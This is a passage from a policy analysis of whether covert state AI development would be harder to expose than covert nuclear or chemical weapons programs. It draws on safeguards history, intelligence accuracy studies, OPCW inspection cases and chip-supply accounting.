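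Layers of monitoring also have to cover every way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to get it caught. If monitors would have a 21 percent chance of missing a hidden site but a 60 percent chance of missing a forbidden run in a declared data center, the state will use the declared data center, and the system's chance of catching it is 40 percent. They note that this simple rule does not account for a state that commits small violations by several routes at once.

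### No harder, or easier

The view that covert AI is no harder to expose than a covert nuclear program can mean that the two are about equally hard to expose, given similar access, or that AI is easier. The first claim has better evidence, at least for large programs. Chips, like fissile material, are a scarce physical input that inspectors could count, and a cluster of 10,000 or more chips leaves traces that outsiders can look for. But the comparison assumes that states agree to count chips and admit inspectors before a covert program has gathered what it needs.

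Expert opinion supports even the modest version less directly than it may seem to. Harack and colleagues say that some AI agreements would be roughly as verifiable as earlier ones on sensitive technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, but they mean agreements similar to those earlier ones, such as deals to share or pool resources. They say that rules about what data centers compute, including limits on training, pose "fundamentally new challenges".

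The strong version of this case is most plausible for locating a very large site, because such a site needs so much power and so many chips. It is also easier to defend when AI is compared with chemical weapons programs rather than nuclear ones, since a chemical program has no single scarce ingredient for inspectors to count. It is weakest on proving a violation, unless a treaty like MIRI's makes an undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

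Even if covert AI development is no harder to expose than a covert nuclear program, that might not be good enough. Scher and colleagues warn that the nuclear and chemical precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The MIRI researchers think the world could not risk even one such failure with superintelligence.

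## How covert nuclear programs were found or missed

Several covert bomb programs ran for years before outsiders could prove what was going on, some in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. People who claim that covert AI would be harder to expose tend to assume that bomb programs are easy to expose.

The table covers seven well-known cases. Many of the dates are approximate because governments have published only part of what they knew. A rival that "knew" about a program may have had anything from a list of odd purchases to the address of a plant.

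| Program | Work began | Rivals knew | Public exposure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | about 1981 | partly in the late 1980s, its full scale only in 1991 | 1991 | suspicious purchases, then a defector and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | about 2000 | by mid-2002 | August 2002 | an exile group's announcement, perhaps after intelligence tips |
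| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | some time before September 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence, by methods still largely secret |
| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | about 2001 | early 2007 | September 2007 (Israeli bombing), April 2008 (US evidence) | photographs from inside the building |
| Libya, centrifuge program | mid-1990s | about 2000 | December 2003 | spying on its supplier and a seized cargo |
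| North Korea, uranium enrichment | late 1990s | 2002 | October 2002 (program), November 2010 (plant) | purchases abroad, then a tour for American visitors |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | about 1974 | 1977 | 1977 (test site), 1993 (bombs) | satellite images, then the government's own admission |

Iraq hid the scale of its program for about ten years. Iran's Natanz plant was exposed two years after construction began, but Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s. Libya's program stayed out of public view for about eight years, although American and British spies had by then infiltrated the smuggling network that supplied it, run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

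In at least four of the seven cases (Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea), purchases, informants or stolen documents identified the program before sensors did. Satellites could photograph the building at Al Kibar, but Syria had put plain walls around the reactor, and photographs from inside were needed to show what the building was. Natanz may belong with these four. Most accounts credit the exile group, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Fordow is hard to classify. Iran told the IAEA about the plant just before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that those governments knew.

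South Africa is the only case in which a satellite clearly made the first detection, and that satellite was Soviet. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) lists the preparation of South Africa's test site and the early construction of Syria's reactor among the developments that American intelligence missed.

Outsiders can suspect a covert nuclear program years before they locate its facilities. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium, but outsiders first saw an enrichment plant there eight years later, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists one at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear complex.

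All seven programs eventually came to light, so the table can't show how many others stayed secret. Baker thinks there are probably few undiscovered programs. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to reveal it, and new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. Those reasons apply less to a program that a state abandoned early and never mentioned.

### Inspections that stopped at declared sites

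Seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None of them acquired a weapon while a member. Baker also finds no attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreements since the early 1970s. Iraq planned such a diversion after it invaded Kuwait, but gave up when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

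The same agreements did not bring to light the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's program operated in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The negotiators had designed the system to check declared material, and Baker collects four explanations for this choice, though he notes that the experts who offer them cite little evidence:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them.
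- They thought most countries could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone.
- They considered wide rights of access politically unacceptable.
- Inspectors had no good methods for finding hidden sites.

The expectation about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq, and the one about technical difficulty became less true as nuclear technology spread.

The IAEA could ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but in practice governments accepted such requests only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. Often, it needed the inspection to get that evidence. It did not carry out a special inspection in Syria even after Israel had bombed the reactor and newspapers had speculated about what the building was.

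Inspectors could still expose a state's false account by checking it against other evidence, even when they didn't know where the secret site was. During the first inspections in North Korea, they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had reported. Syria told the IAEA that one suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

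### The Additional Protocol and environmental sampling

The discoveries in Iraq led governments to strengthen the system. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed some measures it had not been using, such as environmental sampling at declared sites. It then negotiated a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, which applies only to states that separately accept it. More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have done so.

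A state that accepts the protocol must report its nuclear material and also describe the other buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but if the state cannot give them access, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at a nearby place or by other means.

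Inspectors typically take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory then examines the particles. Natural uranium contains a known share of uranium-235, so a particle with a noticeably different share must come from material that someone has processed. A short visit can therefore reveal work that stopped long before. Baker describes samples from three suspect sites in Iran, all of which contained uranium particles produced by human activity. Iran struggled to explain the particles, but the IAEA could not determine from them exactly what had happened there. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue in a data center.

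The Additional Protocol's record is good but short. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making fissile material while under the protocol, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while applying it. The protocol may have deterred others, but states that intend to cheat may also avoid accepting it. The IAEA also often takes a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

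The protocol did not end the inspectors' dependence on intelligence tips. Baker examines the four states in which the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that the United Nations Security Council had granted after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four states, although almost all of this evidence comes from states that did not have the protocol in force. An AI inspectorate would presumably depend on the same help, and would have little information to act on if intelligence agencies had missed a site or preferred to protect their sources.

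### How accurate intelligence agencies have been

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate nuclear programs. *Misestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2014) studies American failures to predict nuclear weapons programs. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) cites that work as evidence of a trend toward overestimates, with some underestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated or correctly judged it. The paper attributes this mainly to policy, with smaller contributions from culture, organizations and institutions.

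Bollfrass reached almost the opposite result using archives and declassified documents. In an article for Good Authority, he calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. By his count, the continental European agencies he studied were wrong half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) falls in between. It examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and finds that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct, and that accuracy improved markedly in the 1960s.

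Researchers probably disagree partly because they count different cases. A study of states that tried to build weapons leaves out many easy cases in which analysts correctly concluded that a country had no program. Including those cases can make overall accuracy high even if analysts have a poor record on covert plants. If five of 100 countries have covert programs and analysts report "no program" for all 100, they are right 95 percent of the time but miss every covert program. The studies also mix questions about what a country can do with questions about what it intends, and an agency may be much better at judging what a country can do.

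American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build a nuclear bomb. Intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised foreign governments because their analysts had misread the country's intentions. India did not hide its facilities, and the analysts in Bollfrass's study usually described its capabilities accurately. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but acknowledged that India might prepare a simple demonstration unnoticed. American, British and West German analysts also assumed that India would not use foreign-supplied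 equipment for an explosion, but the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied. A later American review found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to India's plans.

Argentina hid a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu until announcing it in 1983. American intelligence came closest to detecting the plant, but after the announcement it still could not independently confirm that Argentina was able to enrich uranium. IAEA officials were the first foreigners to visit. Argentina never built a bomb, and Bollfrass thinks it probably never intended to.

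He also found that intelligence agencies made more mistakes about large and complex nuclear programs and more often mischaracterized countries that produced nuclear energy. He found better estimates where inspections were stricter, even when inspectors checked only open installations. The United States and China have large and complex AI industries that no foreign inspectors check, so they resemble the cases in which nuclear intelligence was least accurate.

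Good intelligence doesn't always lead to exposure either. Sokolski's project produced histories of eight cases, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, but policymakers had other priorities, and the agencies' wish to protect their sources on Khan complicated public discussion. The United States moved much faster against South Korea and Taiwan, where politics favored action. Some long delays between a program's start and its public exposure therefore reflect a choice to keep quiet, and a fair comparison with AI should not count them as failures of detection.

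### Enrichment plants became smaller too

Uranium enrichment has become more efficient, and rising efficiency is also one of the main reasons to expect covert AI to become harder to find. The early nuclear powers relied largely on gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. The molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through a little more often. Each barrier enriches the gas so slightly that it must pass through thousands of them to reach weapon grade. The American wartime plant at Oak Ridge was about half a mile long.

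A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, which leaves more uranium-235 near the center. One centrifuge separates the two kinds far better than one diffusion barrier does and uses much less electricity. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and it takes roughly 5,000 of them to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity at weapon grade. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit. A plant that made this amount in a year of 8,760 hours would therefore draw an average of

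5,000 × 2,400 / 8,760 ≈ 1,400 kilowatts.

Centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, which lowers the power demand to about 29 kilowatts, roughly what 40 H100 chips draw. A diffusion plant is also hard to build at small scale, whereas a state can add centrifuges a few at a time and put them in an ordinary industrial hall or, as Iran did at Fordow, inside a mountain.

Some states hid enrichment without using centrifuges. Argentina's secret plant used diffusion. Iraq relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, which uses a lot of power. The United States had largely abandoned that method after the Second World War, and Iraq's use of it went unnoticed partly because few analysts expected anyone to revive it. Centrifuges made enrichment faster and easier to hide, since they eliminated most of the heat and power demand that a foreign government might look for. Baker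 reports that, according to critics, the IAEA still schedules some inspections around older, slower technology.

Foreign governments still learned of the covert centrifuge programs at Natanz and Fordow and in Libya and North Korea. A centrifuge needs strong, precisely made rotors and special electrical equipment, so investigators turned toward suppliers and shipments. It also has to process uranium, which leaves particles for inspectors to find. Even with efficient centrifuges, a program could shrink only so far, because a bomb requires a certain amount of fissile material.

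### A model of concealment against detection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) expect technology to keep changing how likely covert programs are to be found. They argue that AI could replace some of the experts a weapons program needs, while 3D printing could produce parts such as centrifuge rotors without conspicuous factories or imports. If they are right, nuclear programs will become a less demanding standard for covert AI to meet. They model what happens if technologies for hiding a program improve faster than those for finding it.

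The model gives each side a score. Concealment, P, starts at 20, and detection, D, starts at 50, to represent a present advantage for the searchers. The proliferator's advantage after t years is

A(t) = P(t) − D(t).

Concealment grows quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits such as the supply of material:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)).

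The growth rate g takes three values. The slowest corresponds to a doubling about every three years, the middle one to every 25 months and the fastest to every seven months. Detection improves in jumps, because Allison and Herzog think governments usually upgrade it after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting an attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4A)),

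so it falls as the proliferator's advantage grows, but never below 10 percent.

They then assume that states make covert attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. In one version this rate stays constant. In another it rises to as much as four times that level once concealment is far ahead, because more states see a chance to succeed. They also test a much larger investment in detection, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and a sharper response to differences between the scores. Their results imply these chances of at least one undetected attempt in ten years:

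| Concealment doubles about every | Ordinary detection, constant rate of attempts | Ordinary detection, rising rate of attempts | Large detection investment, rising rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Searchers stay ahead for a little over six years with the slowest growth, and early investment in detection removes almost all of the risk. Investment helps much less with the fastest growth, and Allison and Herzog turn to controls on the technology and to reducing states' desire for weapons.

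Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the argument rather than as a forecast, and its numbers should be treated with caution. The starting scores imply that searchers today would detect more than 99.99 percent of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the histories of Iraq, Libya and Syria. Allison and Herzog draw on the IAEA's target of about 90 percent for detecting diversion to set how strongly detection depends on the gap between the scores. Baker explains that this target applies to the most sensitive material at declared facilities. It is therefore little guide to the chance of finding a secret plant.

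The model's results also depend heavily on the assumed rate of attempts. If the rate stays at 0.05 a year and searchers always have at least a 10 percent chance of detecting an attempt, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade cannot exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.90 = 0.45, which puts the chance of at least one at no more than 36 percent. The model's figure for the fastest growth, 33 percent, is close to that maximum. Allison and Herzog get the rate by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a program in a given year. They compare it with the number of clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991, which they put at four, or two if those that began before 1991 are excluded. That comparison leaves out Libya, and it is impossible to tell from discovered programs how many others escaped notice.

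It is also disputed whether concealment would grow as fast as commercial AI. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programs, as many did with earlier equipment that required practical skill and capable institutions. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because ordinary businesses already use it, so states will have people who know how to work with it. This reply is more convincing for design and planning than for running a centrifuge plant, where a state still has to obtain uranium, build the machines and keep them spinning.

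## How covert chemical weapons programs were found or missed

Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, because a plant that makes them can look like a pesticide factory and buy many of the same materials. The best-known covert programs stayed at least partly hidden until an insider talked, a government fell or someone used the weapons. Routine inspections of declared chemical plants exposed none of them, although several predate the treaty that created those inspections.

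### What inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how much peaceful industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and VX, and other chemicals that have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

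Every year the parties declare what their plants did with these chemicals and what they expect to do next, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) explains. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites, and the OPCW monitors trade in the listed chemicals. Small producers are largely exempt. For example, a Schedule 3 plant must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and it is open to routine inspection only above 200 tonnes.

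The lists omit some dangerous chemicals, including chlorine, because industry uses so much of it. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) repeats that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to harm people, whatever its origin. A government that releases chlorine as a weapon therefore breaks the convention, even though routine inspectors do not account for the world's chlorine. A limit on training FLOP would develop a similar gap as methods improve, because developers could train dangerous models while staying under the limit.

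### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site. The inspection must go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. The MIRI draft treaty for AI instead requires consensus to start an inspection.

Despite this favorable rule, no party requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for improvised missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. In March 2026, France and at least one other government used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

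Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser has to name a site and give its reasons, which may reveal how it got its information. It will also be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The host, meanwhile, gets time to prepare, with at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and up to 108 more hours before it must let them into the site. Those five days may be too short to clean a chemical plant thoroughly, but they are ample time to stop a training run and delete the files.

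Domestic politics also affects inspections. John Bolton, then a senior American diplomat, blamed poor management at the OPCW when reporters asked why Washington had requested no inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. To protect American sites, both houses of Congress had also passed language letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says this language directly contradicts the convention.

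In March 2026, the head of the OPCW told member states that his staff had no authority to investigate allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan on their own initiative. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would have to wait for a government to make an accusation before investigating.

### Defectors, scientists and attacks

The table gives approximate dates for five cases. For Libya and Syria, the starting date is the year each government joined the convention and made a false declaration.

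| What stayed hidden | From about | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's production of VX | 1988 | 1995 | a senior official's defection |
| Soviet and Russian work on Novichok nerve agents | 1970s | 1992 | a scientist's newspaper article |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant | 1993 | 1995 | residues in soil, then an attack |
| Libya's undeclared mustard agent | 2004 | 2011 | the fall of the government |
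| Syria's undeclared bombs and rockets | 2013 | 2026 | the fall of the government, then searches |

Foreign governments knew in the 1980s that Iraq had chemical weapons, because it was using them against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. They knew much less about its work on VX, which is more lethal than sarin and lingers longer. Iraq's main chemical weapons complex operated under the name of a pesticide enterprise. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, but Iraq kept denying that it had produced VX in quantity.

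In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly handed over many documents, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and later admitted to making 3.9 tonnes of VX. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. Many officials gave this claim less weight, but after the 2003 invasion American searchers found only old munitions and no active stockpile. An insider can help show that a program exists or that it has ended, if governments are willing to believe either kind of report.

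Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok agents in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a Moscow institute, helped keep the work secret by checking that no traces escaped for foreign spies to find. In 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the program in *Moscow News*. Russia prosecuted Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. By then, insiders had also revealed the Soviet biological weapons program.

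Mirzayanov's disclosure did not lead to inspections. Russia joined the convention in 1997 without declaring any Novichok agents, which were not on the convention's lists. In 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports that a British minister called Russian responsibility the only plausible explanation and that Moscow denied involvement. In 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

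Investigators may be able to identify a poison after it is used without learning where it was made. In February 2026, five European governments concluded from samples of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's remains that he had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, but the OPCW notes that laboratories have been able to synthesize it since the 1990s. The samples alone could not lead inspectors to a laboratory.

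The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo built its sarin plant in a village near Mount Fuji. The plant never produced as much as the group's leaders wanted, but the group made enough sarin to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the injured. In July, people living near the group's compound complained of foul smells, and by November a police laboratory had found traces in the soil there that pointed to sarin. After a newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995, the group began to hide the plant's purpose and destroy its chemicals. Police had still not raided the compound when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway that March, killing more than a dozen people.

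Police in this case had a suspicion, a location and chemical evidence months before the attack, and unlike foreign inspectors they could get a warrant. They did not act in time, partly because they were cautious about investigating a registered religious organization.

Outsiders can sometimes find a chemical plant before anyone inside confesses, as happened in Libya. In the late 1980s the United States publicly accused Libya of building a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, which Libya said would make medicines. American intelligence had followed the project partly through its foreign suppliers, including a West German company. Libya gave up its program in 2003, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. It did not declare a smaller stock, including several hundred filled artillery shells. Although inspectors worked in Libya in the years that followed,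 this stock came to light only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. A finished stock needs no factory and few staff, so outsiders had fewer ways to notice it than they had with Rabta.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. By May 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and of the declared chemicals that ships had carried away in 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

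The inspectors knew early on that Syria's declaration had gaps. They have reported 26 unresolved issues since 2014, of which only seven have been settled. The use of sarin also contradicted Syria's account. The OPCW blamed the government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin or resumed production. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had. Syria completed none of the required steps, and OPCW members suspended some of its rights the next year.

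None of this showed the inspectors where the missing weapons were or led to a challenge inspection. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Syria could have obstructed the inspectors, so it is hard to know what they would have achieved, but a refusal to admit them would itself have been evidence.

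After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new government helped the OPCW look for undeclared chemical weapons sites. Syria had previously declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons program. From March 2025, its teams visited over 20 of these, interviewed former chemical weapons experts and collected samples. Buried barrels at one location contained two chemical warfare agents. By May 2026, the OPCW thought at least four of the places it had visited might be sites Syria should have declared.

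That is roughly one in five so far. At that rate, the total for all 100 suspected sites would be about 20, but it could be higher or lower because inspectors did not choose the first sites at random and are still analyzing what they found. The number of suspected sites is therefore a poor estimate of how much Assad hid.

The biggest discovery came that same month, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. In August they verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that a team found equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons in early November, and that the government had by then handed over more than 100,000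 pages of documents.

Even with a cooperative government, evidence can disappear. In August 2025, experts from the old regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors couldn't visit until January 2026 because the area was unsafe, and by then the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had taken them away on December 24 and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where inspectors found components that might have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

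### Al-Shifa and the cost of a weak accusation

Governments can also accuse the wrong plant. On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to VX production. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an intelligence source had collected near the factory. They said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, and that EMPTA had no commercial use.

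Critics questioned almost every step of this argument. The public evidence rested on one sample that outsiders could not examine, and it was unclear exactly where the source had collected it or who had handled it afterward. Chemists disagreed about whether EMPTA had lawful uses and whether a laboratory could mistake a related pesticide for it. Even a correct result would not have shown that the factory made the EMPTA, which could have come from elsewhere. Scientists working for the factory's owner later sampled the ruins and found no trace of EMPTA, but their tests could not settle the matter either, because they came after an explosion and a delay. The factory did make medicines, including some for a United Nations-approved sale to Iraq.

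The United States stood by its claim but opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. It later unfroze the owner's assets without proving a link to chemical weapons. Independent inspectors could have tested the claim before the strike destroyed the factory, but Sudan had not yet joined the convention, so the United States had no right to request an inspection.

Whether Iran has a covert chemical weapons program is also disputed. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, relies on American and Israeli assessments and acknowledges that such estimates warrant scrutiny. Russia's envoy to the OPCW calls the accusations unsubstantiated in TASS's *West targeting Iran at OPCW*.

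### What this implies for covert AI

The chemical record suggests that a dual-use plant can stay well hidden until someone talks or the weapon is used, although Rabta is an important exception. Suspicion often came early, and foreign governments sometimes knew which country was cheating, but they had more trouble finding the right building and persuading others of what went on inside. If AI data centers are as hard to tell apart as chemical plants, a treaty would need inspectors who can enter undeclared sites and governments prepared to send them, since the right to a challenge inspection has done little by itself.

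Using a secret AI model might be less likely to expose a covert program than using a nerve agent. A sarin attack leaves victims and chemical residues, whereas a state could use a secret model for planning or research without any outward sign. Even chemical attacks can take a long time to attribute. In January 2026, the OPCW published its findings on a 2016 attack in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, more than nine years after it happened.

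Frontier AI clusters have so far been too large to hide as easily as some chemical weapons programs. Aum Shinrikyo put its sarin plant in a single building, and Syria's 75 cylinders could disappear from a base in a day. Even the 10,000 H100s needed to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month would draw roughly 12 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a site half that size, and the largest current runs need far more. This size gives outsiders something to look for during training that they often lack with a nerve agent plant. The advantage shrinks once training ends, because the finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and store more easily than Libya stored its shells.

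## Whether AI chips can be tracked like fissile material

The Oxford and MIRI proposals would account for AI chips much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material, so that a covert program could be no larger than the missing chips would allow. Chip tracking is therefore the main support for the view that covert AI development is no harder to expose than a covert nuclear weapons program. Its success depends on how closely chips resemble fissile material and how accurately anyone can count them. The best evidence so far about the count comes from American export controls, which have failed to stop many chips.

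### Chips and fissile material compared

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | States with an enrichment or reprocessing plant | A few companies, with most of the best chips coming from Taiwan |
| World stock | About 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium | About 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
| What it emits | Radiation, which is weak for uranium | Nothing when switched off, heat when in use |
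| How long it lasts | Thousands of years or more | Probably several years |
| Substitutes | Almost none | Older chips, other makers' chips, rented chips |

Chip production is easier to monitor than the production of fissile material. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium or separated plutonium, several of them in secret, but there is no known case of a secret factory for advanced AI chips.

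A covert AI program also needs a larger share of the world's chips than a covert nuclear program needs of the world's plutonium. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, treats 660,000 H100e as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. The 10,000 H100s that could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month are about one part in 2,200 of that stock. One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, is about one part in 70,000 of the world's separated plutonium. Chip accounting could therefore be some 30 times less precise than plutonium accounting and still reveal a program of that size. This margin shrinks as the world makes more chips.

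Radiation is of limited help in tracking fissile material. Detectors at ports can pick up plutonium, but modest shielding hides much of the radiation from highly enriched uranium. AI chips in a crate emit no radiation and look like other electronics. They become easier to notice when someone plugs in thousands of them.

A missing chip loses importance within years, whereas plutonium that vanished from a plant in 1975 would still work in a bomb today. In online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, one reader guesses that most chips break after about five years, but cites no data. New production would also shrink a hidden stock's share of the world total. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so a hidden stock of 660,000 would fall from 3 percent of the total to a third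 of 1 percent, even if every chip still worked. Better training methods would have the opposite effect, because they would let the hidden chips accomplish more.

The largest difference is that one source of computing power can replace another. A practical nuclear bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, but a developer who can't get Nvidia's H100 chips can use about three times as many of its older A100s, or chips from another maker, though this takes more electricity and engineering. A developer can also rent chips abroad and use them over a network, which has no nuclear equivalent.

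Chemical precursors are harder to account for than AI chips or fissile material, because many companies make them and ship them in bulk. Each AI chip is expensive and has a serial number.

### From lithography machine to server

Production of an advanced chip begins with ASML's lithography machines. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML sells only a few dozen a year. TSMC uses them to print processors on silicon wafers. A wafer holds about 60 dies (separate pieces of silicon) the size of the H100's, and some are defective.

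The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor in use. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, and companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine. Cloud companies and other data center owners buy the servers, and some resell or lease them.

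Monitors can check their count of finished chips against memory deliveries. Each H100 uses five working stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered 5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would have to ask what happened to the other 500,000 stacks, which is enough for another 100,000 chips.

Servers are much harder to track once they are on sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the supply chain was too complicated to track and attributed the smuggling of Nvidia chips to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

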